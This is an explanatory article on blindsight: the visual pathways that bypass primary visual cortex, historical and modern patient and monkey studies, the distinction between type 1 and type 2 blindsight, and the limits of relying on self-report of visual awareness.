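# Blindsight: vision without conscious seeing, Peter Watts's novel, and the reliability of self-report

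## The two routes from the eye and the discovery of blindsight

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the visual part of the brain to respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The best-known early case is a patient whom researchers call D.B. Surgeons had removed a growth from the visual cortex on one side of his brain, and afterwards he reported seeing nothing in the opposite half of the scene. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz flashed lights into that half and asked D.B. to guess where they were. His guesses matched the true positions closely when he reached with a finger, above all for larger targets, but only weakly when he moved his eyes, according to the summary in *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls that D.B. was the most surprised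 of anyone and did not regard the successful guesses as his own seeing.

Weiskrantz defined blindsight as "visual capacity in the absence of acknowledged awareness" after damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the area at the back of the brain that receives most visual signals first. The word "acknowledged" makes the definition depend on what patients are willing to say about their experience. Researchers later distinguished type 1 blindsight, in which the person reports no awareness at all, from type 2, in which the person reports some feeling that something happened. Berlucchi (2003), in *Some Recent Developments in the Neurobiology of Consciousness*, notes that the word now also covers any visually guided behaviour without a matching conscious experience, including behaviour in patients with other kinds of brain damage.

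*Blindsight* is also a 2006 science fiction novel by the Canadian writer Peter Watts, about a crew sent to meet aliens that are highly intelligent but not conscious. Watts named it after the condition because patients with blindsight seem to perceive without awareness, and the novel extends this idea to intelligence in general.

### From the retina to the cortex

Light entering the eye falls on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eyeball. Receptor cells there pass signals through intermediate cells to the retinal ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. In monkeys and humans, most of these fibres end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026) puts the share for primates at about 90% of ganglion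 cells. Cells in the LGN send fibres to V1, which older papers call striate cortex. V1 holds a complete, finely detailed map of the visual field and feeds a network of more than 30 further visual areas, as *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* describes.

Damage to V1 on one side of the brain blinds the opposite half of the visual field, not the opposite eye. The lens inverts the image, so light from the right half of the scene lands on the left half of each retina. In the left eye, that is the half nearer the temple, and its fibres stay on the left side of the brain. In the right eye, it is the half nearer the nose, and its fibres cross to the left side at the optic chiasm, the junction behind the eyes where the two optic nerves meet. Signals from everything to the right of the point of gaze therefore reach the left LGN and the left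 V1, whichever eye the light entered.

Homonymous hemianopia is the loss of the same half of the visual field in both eyes. It results from damage behind the chiasm, most often along the fibres from the LGN to V1, according to *Unveiling the Riddoch phenomenon*. *Injuries to the Head Illustrating Functions of the Cortex*, an old surgical report on gunshot wounds, describes a man shot on one side of the head and concludes that the left visual cortex serves the right side of space, not the right eye. Because V1 is a map of the visual field, a small injury causes a small patch of blindness in the matching place, and losing all of V1 on one side causes blindness in half the field. The blind field is the region where the patient reports seeing nothing.

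### The direct route to the midbrain

A smaller bundle of fibres bypasses both the LGN and V1, running straight from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that links vision to movements of the eyes, head and arms. Katz and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10% of primate ganglion cells send fibres this way. Most of these cells belong to a type that responds well to motion and flicker and poorly to fine detail. The human optic nerve contains roughly a million fibres, so even 5% would be about 50,000. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, counted ten places in the primate brain that receive fibres from the retina, and estimated that the pathways outside the main one contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

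The proportions are very different in other animals. In mice, the vast majority of ganglion cells project to the superior colliculus. In fish and frogs, the corresponding structure, called the optic tectum, is the brain's main visual centre and receives most of its input directly from the retina. The primate arrangement therefore evolved later. Most signals from the eye now go to the cortex, but the older connection persists.

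The effects of injury match these proportions. *The Evolution of the Pulvinar Complex in Primates* reports that tree shrews, close relatives of primates, can lose V1 on both sides and still recognise forms and patterns, follow a moving piece of food, grasp it and avoid obstacles while running. Losing V1 impairs primates far more. Removing the colliculus leaves rodents and tree shrews profoundly unresponsive to their surroundings, whereas monkeys mainly show deficits in attention and eye movements.

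### How a visual field test works

Perimetry is the usual way to map a blind field. The person looks steadily at a central point while small lights appear one at a time in different places, and presses a button whenever they see one. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* points out that "seeing" here means consciously experiencing the light, so the resulting chart maps where the person reports such experiences.

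The finding that a patient known as T.N. was completely blind depended on the patient's own report. Two strokes had destroyed most of T.N.'s visual cortex on both sides. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes how examiners tested T.N. with white circles one degree across, about the width of a little fingernail at arm's length. The circles, some steady and some flickering 20 times a second, appeared for 0.3 seconds each and covered 64 positions on a grid in front of the patient. T.N. reported none of them.

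A person may fail to report a light on such a test for several reasons. The signals may not have reached any part of the brain that could use them. They may have reached areas that can guide a movement without producing any experience. Or the person may have had a faint or peculiar experience and not counted it as seeing a light. The last explanation is plausible. *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* describes eight patients with blindness from brain damage, all of whom reported at least an occasional sensation linked to stimuli in the blind field. One said, "I could sense there was movement."

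Awareness means having a conscious experience of the stimulus. A report is the outward sign of that experience, such as a word or a key press, and a person may have an experience without reporting it. In a forced-choice test, the person must pick one of the offered answers, even when guessing, for instance whether a line was horizontal or vertical. The test does not ask about experience. With two possible answers, guessing gives about 50 right in 100. The chance of getting 65 or more right by luck is below 2 in 1,000, so a patient who does so has almost certainly used information from the blind field, provided that no light strayed into the seeing half.

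Forced choice does not measure awareness, so a patient with dim but conscious sight could also score highly. Weiskrantz therefore collected both a forced choice and a report of awareness on every trial. The patient had two keys for the forced choice and two "commentary keys" for indicating whether there had been any experience, however slight. *A little history goes a long way* counts this among Weiskrantz's main contributions, because earlier work on monkeys and patients had left it unclear what, if anything, they experienced. The commentary keys probe experience far more thoroughly than a single button press in perimetry, but they still rely on self-report, with no independent check on whether the patient has left something out.

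### The dual-process account and its two claims

The usual explanation for the gap between what patients say and what they can do is the dual-process account of vision. It holds that one set of visual processes guides action without awareness while another produces conscious seeing. In the most familiar version, the route from the eye through V1 produces conscious sight, and the route through the superior colliculus guides the eyes and hands unconsciously. On this view, blindsight is the unconscious guidance that remains when the route through V1 is lost.

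This hypothesis combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that some vision is unconscious, and the second is that unconscious vision is subcortical, meaning it depends on structures below the cortex such as the colliculus. Either claim could be true and the other false. For example, if patients have faint experiences that they do not report, their remaining vision might rely on the midbrain and still be conscious.

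The cortex might equally well produce unconscious vision. The usual example is D.F., a patient with a severe deficit in recognising shapes. *The Role of Haptic Expectations in Reaching to Grasp* describes how patients like D.F. perform at chance when they report an object's shape, size or orientation, yet their hands take the right posture as they reach to pick it up. Damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, can impair reaching and grasping without preventing patients from judging an object's location and shape. If the guidance of D.F.'s hand is unconscious, it appears to come from the parietal cortex.

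The colliculus is also less independent of V1 than the familiar version requires. It receives visual signals both directly from the eye and through fibres from V1. To find out which source matters, Katz and colleagues recorded from the colliculus of two macaque monkeys before and during a temporary block of the LGN on the same side. Before the block, 115 cells responded to pictures with an average of 43 extra spikes (electrical impulses) per second. During the block, the average fell to 0.8, a drop of 98%. Cells that fire just before an eye movement continued to do so, which rules out the possibility that the block had simply disabled the colliculus. Moving, flickering and looming patterns, chosen to suit the direct fibres from the retina, were no more effective than still ones. Silencing V1 itself had nearly the same effect as the block when the picture fell entirely within the blinded part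 of the visual field.

The monkeys' behaviour also counts against the simple account. With the LGN blocked, they failed to look at 90% of the targets in the affected region, compared with 13% beforehand, so an intact direct route was evidently not enough to give them blindsight immediately. The experiment lasted only hours, though, and blindsight in monkeys may depend on changes over weeks or months. Katz and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which the colliculus did respond to visual stimuli in monkeys with long-standing V1 damage. They also cite work in which silencing the colliculus abolished the vision such monkeys had recovered. The colliculus may therefore be essential to blindsight without being a second visual system that was already working before the injury. Its signals after an injury could come from the retina, or from other routes through the thalamus and the surviving parts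 of the cortex.

### Riddoch's soldiers and Holmes's objection

The first detailed evidence of vision in blind fields came from the First World War. According to *Sir Gordon Morgan Holmes (1876–1965)*, rifle bullets of the period were small and fast, and could pass through the skull without wrecking the brain around their path. The British helmet was shaped like a soup bowl, and some historians think it left the lower back of the head exposed. As a result, neurologists saw many survivors with localised damage to the visual cortex.

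George Riddoch, then a temporary officer in the Royal Army Medical Corps, published observations of such men in 1917. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* gives their number as ten. They could not see a stationary object in the blind field, but they noticed it once it moved. Riddoch concluded that the brain handles movement as a special kind of visual perception. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* reports the same pattern in a recent patient, S.T., tested in the laboratory. After a stroke, S.T. could not detect still, bright dots of any size tested in the blind field, but saw the same dots when they moved at 10 degrees per second.

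Riddoch's soldiers did not have blindsight in the strict sense, since they said they saw the movement. Their cases showed that an area of the visual field can test as blind with still lights without being blind to everything. Their reports were also evidence of conscious vision after V1 damage, recorded more than half a century before anyone proposed that the remaining vision was unconscious.

Gordon Holmes, the leading authority on these injuries, rejected Riddoch's conclusion. He and the eye surgeon William Lister had tested the visual fields of more than 400 wounded soldiers. Men confined to bed had repeated tests with a hand-held instrument, then moved on to larger apparatus as they recovered. *Gordon Holmes and the Irish spirit of adventure* recounts that Holmes worked out each bullet's path from its entry and exit wounds, and examined the brain himself when a patient died. This work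 convinced him that damage to the visual cortex did not remove one element of sight and spare another. In 1918 he wrote of the occipital lobe, which contains V1, that "occipital lesions do not produce true dissociations of function with intact retinal sensibility".

Zeki (2015), in *Area V5*, explains why the objection prevailed. Neurologists at the time recognised only one visual area, V1, and Riddoch placed the special mechanism for motion inside it. It was hard to see how a bullet through V1 could destroy everything there except the machinery for motion. The reasoning was fair, but V1 is not the only visual area. From 1969 onwards, anatomists identified a separate area, now called MT or V5, whose cells specialise in motion and which receives some signals that bypass V1. Zeki helped identify it and so is an interested party, but the anatomy does resolve Holmes's objection. Riddoch's evidence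 had meanwhile dropped out of the literature and resurfaced only after 1993.

### Helen

*Roots of blindsight* (2004) summarises late nineteenth-century opinion as holding that vision without V1 was impossible in humans and doubtful in monkeys. By the middle of the twentieth century, animal research was making it clear that monkeys kept some visual abilities even after V1 was removed on both sides. It was much less clear what monkeys could do with those abilities in daily life until researchers studied a rhesus monkey named Helen.

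Weiskrantz had removed Helen's V1 in Cambridge in the 1960s. Humphrey, then a doctoral student in the laboratory, first met her a year after the operation, when she seemed completely blind. He reasoned that the older route to the midbrain was still intact, and that if a frog can see with its tectum, a monkey might too. While Weiskrantz was away at a conference, Humphrey sat and played with Helen, offering her treats for any attempt to respond to him by sight. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and in less than a week she was reaching for a small light when it flashed. After seven years she could run around a cluttered arena, avoid the obstacles and find peanuts on the floor.

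*New Scientist* put the monkey on its cover in 1972 as "a blind monkey that sees everything". Humphrey disagreed. She seemed unsure of herself, stumbled about as if in the dark when upset or frightened, and could not recognise faces or food by sight. After eight years of study, Humphrey (1974) concluded in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex* that she had permanently lost "focal" vision, roughly the kind used to examine and identify things, but had kept "ambient" vision, the kind used to get around. On this reading, she had the capacity for ambient vision from the start but did not show it at first.

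Helen's case is good evidence that a primate can do a great deal with very little V1, but weaker evidence for the frog comparison that inspired it. The 1974 paper describes the removal as almost total, so some V1 tissue remained. Her long recovery also has more than one possible explanation. She may have learned to use signals that were always available, or her brain may have strengthened connections that had carried little signal before, as Katz and colleagues suggest for V1 damage in general. Her uncertainty was striking to someone who knew her well, but it could not establish whether she had visual experiences, because a monkey cannot describe them.

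Unlike animals, human patients could be asked what they saw. Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost did this in 1973 with people who had lost part of their visual field. Weiskrantz followed with D.B. in 1974, the year the condition was named blindsight.

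## What people and monkeys can do without primary visual cortex

### Unseen lights and the first human tests

Pöppel, Held and Frost told their patients to move their eyes, on command, to a light that had come on somewhere in the blind field. Kronemer and colleagues, in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, quote a typical reaction to such tasks: "How can I look at something I haven't seen?" According to *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*, the patients directed saccades, the quick jumps by which the eyes change their point of gaze, towards the light, while denying any awareness of it and suggesting that they had responded by chance. Fayel and colleagues later repeated the experiment with similar results. Their patients did no better than chance at saying whether a light had appeared, yet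 their eyes still went towards it. On the blind side, these movements started later and fell shorter than those of healthy people.

In 1974, Weiskrantz and colleagues tested D.B., who had lost the right V1 and with it the left half of the visual field, as *Visualizing the blind brain* describes. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* credits this work, which went beyond locating lights, with early evidence that a patient can use the orientation of a small line to guide a hand towards it while claiming to be unaware of the line.

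Some of this success depends on the experimenter. Macpherson (2015), in *The structure of experience, the nature of the visual*, points out that in a forced-choice test the experimenter supplies the alternatives and makes sure one is right. Patients on their own cannot reliably think of two candidates that include the correct one. This applies less to reaching and looking, where the patient picks a position from a continuous range, which is one reason the pointing results impressed people.

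Sceptics had two simpler explanations. Light might scatter inside the eye and reach the part of the retina that serves the seeing half of the visual field, or patients might glance towards the target without meaning to. Weiskrantz tested the first explanation using the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. Patients failed to detect a light that fell exactly on the disc but reliably detected the same light in the blind field around it, so the light was not scattering enough to help them. Researchers dealt with the second explanation by continuously recording eye position.

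### T.N. in the corridor

Stray light could not have helped the patient T.N., who is blind on both sides and so has no seeing half for it to reach. In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), de Gelder and colleagues report that brain imaging showed no functioning visual cortex. They placed barriers along a long corridor and filmed T.N. walking down it.

According to a Hanover College teaching page, the researchers told T.N. that the corridor was empty and that he would not need his cane. He agreed reluctantly, and a researcher walked behind him in case he stumbled. T.N. sidestepped a box, avoided a tripod and reached the far end. The deception was useful because someone who believes a corridor is empty has no reason to search it for obstacles.

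The walk is harder to interpret than a forced choice because nobody knows how many obstacles a blind man would avoid by luck or by following the wall. T.N. might also have used echoes. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, concedes in *Blind man navigates obstacle course perfectly* that this can't be ruled out, but calls it extremely unlikely because the corridor was silent. De Gelder told the service that the ability belongs to a part of vision "for orienting and doing in the world, rather than for understanding", and that everyone uses it all the time. The film supports the first claim much better than the second, because it shows what one man could do without a working V1, and healthy people have V1 to help them avoid a box.

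### G.Y. and moving targets

The corridor test also showed little about which features of a scene T.N. was using. Researchers learned more about this from G.Y., who lost nearly all of his left V1 in a road accident at age eight and is blind in the right half of the field, except near the centre of gaze. Weiskrantz moved a target along straight and curved paths through the blind half, and G.Y. could copy the paths with his hand everywhere in it while keeping his eyes still. Some researchers had proposed that blindsight comes from small surviving islands of V1, and for one stroke patient they may be right. But to succeed throughout the blind half, G.Y. would have needed many evenly spread islands, and a fine-grained search found none.

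In the most telling use of the commentary keys that Weiskrantz describes, a small spot swept across 20 degrees of G.Y.'s blind field in one of two directions, and he had to say which. When the spot moved at 15 degrees per second and contrasted strongly with the background, he often reported some experience of it. As the contrast fell, he reported any experience on far fewer trials, but his choices of direction remained highly accurate, even on the trials where he reported none. Slowing the spot had the same effect. Since all the trials involved one patient doing the same task, differences between patients cannot explain the gap between performance and report.

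Zeki gives a different account of slow motion. In an earlier study by Barbur and colleagues, G.Y. was aware of fast, high-contrast movement and could tell its direction, but with slow movement he could do neither. This contradicts the finding that performance survives when awareness disappears. Small differences in the stimulus may explain the conflict. In one test, G.Y. performed at chance when he had to detect a patch of light that faded in gradually, a condition that suits normal vision. When the patch appeared slightly more abruptly, he was almost perfect.

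G.Y. told researchers that he did not "see" or "sense" the moving bar shown in a brain-imaging study, but that he "knew" it had moved and in which direction. He could also name colours shown in his blind field, but he had no conscious perception of them, not even this kind of knowledge.

### Type 1 and type 2

The original definition of blindsight required the absence of acknowledged awareness, so it excluded a patient who "knew" that something had moved. Weiskrantz distinguished type 1 from type 2 in 1998 to accommodate such reports. Type 1 kept the original meaning, and type 2 covered patients who acknowledge an experience of something happening in the blind field but do not call it seeing.

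These labels apply to features of a stimulus as well as to people. Macpherson imagines a red X moving from left to right through a blind field. The patient might report some consciousness of the movement, deny any consciousness of the shape but guess it correctly, and guess the colour no better than chance. This patient would have type 2 blindsight for movement, type 1 blindsight for shape and ordinary blindness for colour.

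The classification also depends on which answers a patient is allowed to give. When Overgaard and colleagues asked a patient known as G.R. whether she could detect anything in the damaged part of her visual field, she answered "no", yet she guessed above chance which of three letters they had shown. On that evidence she had type 1 blindsight. The team then offered her four grades of experience: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". She chose "not seen" on only 3 of 33 trials, which makes her type 2.

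Researchers disagree about what type 2 patients mean by a "feeling". Macpherson argues that it cannot be a feeling in the strict sense, because feelings such as itches and pains concern the patient's own body, while these reports concern something moving in the outside world. That leaves either a conscious thought that something moved or a very thin visual experience of movement. If it is a visual experience, the patient sees movement, and the word "blindsight" no longer fits that part of their vision. Zeki and others who favour this reading use the term "Riddoch syndrome" instead.

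A patient can have a feeling of this kind without any useful ability. *Lights from the Dark* compares two patients who had to discriminate striped patterns in the blind field. L.F. scored at chance and felt nothing. S.L. also scored at chance when the patterns were still, with 55% correct, but reached 66% when they moved and reported "a feeling of something appearing in the blind field". In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, S.L. judged whether an easily discriminable bar moved up or down. She reported a brief glimpse on two-thirds of trials, and on those trials she was right 51% of the time. She was aware that something was there but could not tell which way it was moving, the reverse of G.Y.'s performance with faint or slow spots.

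### The "no light" panel

Helen's progress did not show whether a monkey without V1 has any visual experience. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig found a way to give monkeys something like a commentary key. Their monkeys had lost V1 on only one side, so half of each animal's visual field was blind and the other half was normal.

As Weiskrantz describes the experiment, Cowey and Stoerig first confirmed that the monkeys could locate patches of light very well in the blind half of their visual field. They then trained the monkeys on a different task in the normal half. A light appeared on only some trials, and the monkeys had to press a separate panel when there was no light. Once the monkeys had learned this, the experimenters occasionally showed a light on the blind side, and the monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel.

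The result impressed researchers because it paralleled the human tests. D.B. could point to a light he said he had not seen, and the monkeys could touch a light in one task but classify the same kind of light as "no light" in another. If pressing "no light" means the same thing as a patient saying "I saw nothing," the monkeys have blindsight and not just poor sight. The follow-up, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), reported the same response from all three monkeys with lights well above the detection threshold. In a second test, two lights sometimes appeared together, one on each side, and two of the three monkeys responded as if the one on the blind side were absent.

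A monkey's use of the panel is weaker evidence than a patient's words, however. The monkeys had learned what counts as a light from lights on the normal side. If a light on the blind side gave them a vague sensation unlike anything in their training, "no light" would have been the sensible answer. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* also objects that a person who answers yes or no is reporting an experience, whereas a monkey is choosing the option it expects to earn a reward. In that study too, the monkeys were worse at indicating whether a target was present than at locating it, but their yes-or-no answers still carried some information about the target.

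The 1997 paper also limits its conclusion to brief, static targets, which are the stimuli least likely to produce any awareness in people. Monkeys might treat a fast-moving, high-contrast target differently, as G.Y. did.

### Verbal reports and eye measures in eight patients

Patients dislike being told to guess about things they cannot see, and researchers have long looked for measures that don't require guessing. In one method, patients press a key when a small light comes on in the seeing half of their visual field. They respond more slowly if another light has just appeared, unseen, in the blind half. Another method measures reflexes, especially changes in the size of the pupil, which responds to the pattern and colour of a stimulus even when the amount of light stays the same.

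In 2025, Kronemer and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of such measures with patients' own words. They tested eight patients aged 18 to 80, seven who had had a stroke and one with a head injury, and eight healthy people of similar age and education. The patients stared at a cross while a patterned image appeared for three seconds in either the seeing or the blind field. One image in five was a red target. Patients were asked to press a key when they saw or sensed a target, however faintly, and to indicate which of two ways it was turned. After each block of 40 trials, they described anything they had noticed on either side. A camera recorded their pupils, blinks and microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements that occur while the gaze is held still.

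All eight patients reported at least an occasional experience in the blind field, so the researchers divided them by a threshold set in advance. Four patients reported experiences on more than 10% of blind-field trials and counted as "blind aware". The other four fell below 10% and counted as "blind unaware", which here means rarely aware, since each of them had described between about six and twelve experiences. One mentioned "very slight shadows" and another silver images that "just might have been my brain".

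Eye responses largely followed this division. In the aware group, images in the blind field changed pupil size and the rate of microsaccades in the same way as images in the seeing field, though less strongly and for a shorter time. The unaware group showed no response on average. But the measure was too weak to replace a report. A computer program used the eye data alone to classify whether an image had appeared on a given trial. For the four kinds of image other than the target, it was right 67% of the time in the seeing field, but in the blind field it did not reliably beat chance for either group, though it did better with the aware patients. The aware patients' pupils also did not respond differently to brighter and darker images in the blind field, which fits their descriptions of something vague and without visual detail.

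One of the aware patients, P4, pressed the key for every target on the seeing side and none on the blind side, so by that measure he was completely blind there. His eyes still responded to the images, so the researchers interviewed him. He said he sometimes felt "movement", "vibration" or a patch of static in that part of the field, but he believed these sensations came at random. The researchers ran the task again with targets only and told him to press whenever he had such a sensation, whether or not he thought it was related to the screen. He now responded to 54% of targets in the blind field and judged their orientation correctly on 34 of 54 responses (63%), modestly but significantly above chance.

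None of P4's presses on the blind side came more than five seconds after a target appeared. Targets appeared about eleven seconds apart, so more than half of random presses would have fallen outside that window. His sensations clearly had a visual cause. His earlier score of zero is also less strange given that most images in the original task were not targets, and a man who feels only a vibration cannot tell whether the image that caused it was red. P4 left the sensations out because he did not know they were related to the screen, not because he was concealing them.

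P8, another of the aware patients, responded to only 6% of targets in the blind field. He said he noticed most of the images but saw red as greyish there, so he could not pick out the targets and decided not to respond. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys may have done something similar, detecting a stimulus but giving the answer for "nothing" because it did not match the category they had been trained to report.

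P5 is the best candidate for the opposite case. She rarely reported anything, and her pupils did not respond, but her blinks and microsaccades changed after images in her blind field almost exactly as they did after images she could see. Her brain may have processed the images without awareness, or she may have had experiences that neither the key presses nor the interviews revealed. The researchers leave both possibilities open, and their eye measures cannot distinguish between them because such responses can occur with or without awareness.

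### How common residual vision is, and what it is good for

Not everyone with V1 damage has blindsight. Weiskrantz estimated in 1996 that only a minority of patients showed it, but said nobody knew the true figure. In *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025) pool results from 39 patients whom an Oxford group tested with a single method over about ten years, and class 20 of them as having blindsight. This figure covers both types of blindsight, because the group did not measure awareness in all patients. It is also only a rough guide to how common blindsight is among patients in general, because the 39 were volunteers for vision research and each was tested at one place in the blind field.

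In the Oxford tests, a tone marked the start of each of two intervals, and the patient had to choose the one that contained a stimulus. Patients did best with half a second of drifting stripes, with a median of 85% correct across all 39. The 19 patients who tried to detect faces and outdoor scenes had a median of 64%. Fields of small moving dots gave a median of only 54% in 24 patients, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Not every patient did every test, and among the 19 who did all three, the differences between tests were not statistically significant.

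Movement seems to help most when the moving features are broad and stand out strongly from the background. The dots and the stripes both moved, and both filled a patch five degrees across, about the width of three fingers at arm's length, but the result with dots was poor. Each dot was less than a tenth of a degree wide. The stripes were several times broader and changed from light to dark ten times a second, the combination to which G.Y. had proved most sensitive. The score for the stripes also counted only trials with 50% or 100% contrast, since few patients detect anything fainter. Zeki, who regards these patients' motion vision as conscious, also calls it very impoverished and notes that they cannot tell which way some random-dot patterns are moving.

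Conscious detection of movement varies just as widely. In *Preserved motion perception and the density of cortical projections to V5* (2024), Sungkarat, Chaeyklinthes and colleagues gave 20 patients a standard test with still lights and another with small moving dots. In both tests, patients responded only when they perceived something. The median patient scored 10 percentage points higher with the moving dots, but a quarter scored at least 27 points higher and another quarter at least 7 points lower. The overall advantage was not significantly larger than in healthy people. The researchers object to the use of "blindsight" for such cases in some recent studies, because the patients were aware of the movement. By the same reasoning, a routine eye examination cannot reveal type 1 blindsight, since the examiner never encourages the patient to guess.

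Weiskrantz gives several reasons for the variation. The most important is probably the injury itself, because damage in people almost always spreads beyond V1 into areas that could otherwise have used the remaining signals. Age at injury may also matter, and G.Y. was only eight. Practice matters too, at least in monkeys. *Roots of blindsight* reports that their sensitivity improved and the blind area gradually shrank over several months of testing, but only with sustained practice. Few patients get comparable practice, because the sessions are long and tiring and consist of guessing about things they cannot see. This is also why much of the literature rests on a few people, such as D.B. and G.Y., whom researchers tested intensively for years.

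The list of recorded abilities is still long. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* mentions locating high-contrast targets and telling them apart by eye movements, pointing or speech. Weiskrantz adds colour, which had seemed the least likely. In three patients, sensitivity to light varied with wavelength in the normal way, though it was up to ten times lower than usual. Patients could also tell wavelengths apart by guessing, while reporting no experience of the lights.

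Fine detail and object recognition suffer most. *Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) describes two people, both blind in the right half of the field, who reached for objects there. Before contact, their hands matched the objects' shape, size and orientation at well above chance. When single letters were flashed in the same area and they had to choose among six possibilities, they did only modestly better than chance, although they improved with practice. The remaining vision also seems to be of limited use in daily life, since patients do not know they have it and have no experimenter to tell them when to guess. T.N., for example, normally walked with a cane.

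## The nerve routes that carry vision around primary visual cortex

Patients with V1 damage can point to lights and follow moving spots in the blind field, so some visual signals must still reach the parts of the brain that control movement and choice. Several routes could carry them. Researchers have tested these routes in monkeys by switching off one relay at a time, and in people by comparing brain scans of patients with and without residual vision. The results do not all favour the same route, and much of the disagreement seems to depend on how much of V1 was lost and how long ago.

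### Three routes past V1

The oldest proposed route, suggested in 1969, runs through the midbrain. Fibres from the retina end in the upper layers of the superior colliculus. Cells there project to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, which in turn projects to visual areas outside V1. Each of these links exists, but anatomists have disagreed about whether they connect. Kinoshita, Kato and colleagues (2019) recount in *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar* that one group found hardly any overlap between the part of the pulvinar that receives fibres from the colliculus and the part that projects to visual cortex. Later work, using a tracer that passes backwards from one nerve cell to the next, found a continuous path from the colliculus through the pulvinar to the cortex.

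Another route runs from the eye to the LGN as usual, but from there some fibres bypass V1 and go straight to the motion area MT. In monkeys with intact brains, the LGN's projections to areas outside V1 are fairly weak, according to the review *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex*. If these projections support blindsight, either a weak signal is enough or the connection grows stronger after V1 is injured.

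The cells most likely to carry this signal are the koniocellular cells, small neurons that lie mostly between the main layers of the LGN. Most cells in the main layers project to V1. When V1 is destroyed, they lose their targets and many die, a process called retrograde degeneration. Koniocellular cells survive better, and some project directly to MT.

Koniocellular cells also receive fibres from the colliculus, which makes the routes harder to separate. Sciaccotta, Kipcak and Erisir (2025), in *Morphological and Molecular Distinctions of Parallel Processing Streams Reveal Two Koniocellular Pathways*, studied this connection in tree shrews, whose koniocellular cells have their own layers in the LGN. Only those layers receive input from the colliculus. The collicular fibres' endings resemble those of retinal fibres in shape and in the cells they contact, so they may be able to drive koniocellular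 cells rather than only adjust their activity. If primates have a similar arrangement, a signal could travel from the eye to the colliculus, then to the LGN and on to MT, and silencing either the colliculus or the LGN would stop it.

### Spared cortex and stray light

Surviving islands of V1 or stray light could explain blindsight more simply, without any bypass. The tests described earlier make both explanations unlikely for the patients tested, but it is still reasonable to suspect them in other cases.

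Some researchers have matched the places where a patient shows blindsight with surviving patches of V1. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* cites as counterevidence patients who show similar abilities after losing V1 completely, and imaging studies that found no remaining activity in V1. The patients with complete loss are the better evidence, because imaging can miss a small surviving patch.

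Part of V1 had survived in one of the monkeys that Kinoshita and colleagues tested. When they silenced the pulvinar, this monkey became worse at looking towards targets in most of the affected field, but not at the position that probably corresponded to the surviving cortex. Islands of V1 can therefore support vision, but the monkey's vision elsewhere in the affected field depended at least partly on the pulvinar.

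Stray light is easier to test. In *Blindsight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus* (2010), Schmid, Mrowka and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the monkey's gaze landed within one degree of the target, which diffuse light would make difficult. When they showed the same targets on the optic disc, as Weiskrantz had done with patients, the monkeys' success fell to zero. Scattered light should have activated the healthy V1 next to the injury, but the brain scans showed no consistent response there. The lack of a consistent response also counts against the idea that surviving cortex at the edge of the injury explains the monkeys' success.

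### Switching off the LGN

Schmid and colleagues tested whether blindsight needs the LGN, using two macaques with long-standing damage to V1 on one side. The damage covered a third to a half of the part of V1 on the brain's outer surface and left a blind patch between about two and seven degrees from the centre of gaze.

The monkeys fixed their eyes on a central point while a small rotating checkerboard appeared in the blind patch. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow linked to nerve activity, showed that several visual areas beyond V1, including MT, responded at about 20% of their normal strength. In a separate task, the monkeys had to look at small spots of light. They found roughly half of the highest-contrast spots in the blind patch. When the spots there were faint, they kept looking at the centre, although they reliably found equally faint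 spots on the healthy side.

The researchers then injected the part of the LGN serving the blind patch with a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells. The injection included a substance visible on the scans, which showed that it had spread through a region about 3 mm across. The cortical responses fell to less than 5% of normal, and the monkeys could no longer find even the high-contrast spots. They still found targets on the healthy side, so the drug had not made them drowsy or unwilling to work.

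Schmid and colleagues concluded that direct fibres from the LGN to the cortex, probably from koniocellular cells, carry the signals for blindsight. They doubted that the pulvinar contributes much, partly because its cells seem to respond more to input from the cortex than from the colliculus. But they accepted that the colliculus plays a role, since removing it in earlier experiments had affected the vision that remained without V1, and they proposed that it sends signals to the koniocellular cells. The experiment gives strong evidence that the LGN is a necessary relay in these animals, but it does not show whether the signals entering the LGN came from the retina, the colliculus or both.

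### Blocking the link from the colliculus to the pulvinar

Nine years later, Kinoshita and colleagues found that the pulvinar was important after all. Their two monkeys had much larger injuries. One had lost virtually all of V1 on one side, and the other had lost most of it. Within about two months of the operation, the monkeys looked correctly at high-contrast targets in the affected field on about 90% of trials. The pulvinar experiments began 33 months after the injury in one monkey and 98 months after it in the other.

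The researchers located the right part of the pulvinar by stimulating the colliculus electrically and looking for pulvinar cells that fired 1.3 to 5.1 milliseconds later. Such short and consistent delays suggest a direct connection. They then injected muscimol, another drug that silences nerve cells, into that region. The monkeys missed many more targets in the affected field and were slower to reach those they found. Injections of salt water had no such effect.

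Scans showed that the injection was centred on the pulvinar, but Kinoshita and colleagues concede that some muscimol may have spread to the nearby LGN. They therefore used a second method that blocked only the connection from the colliculus to the pulvinar.

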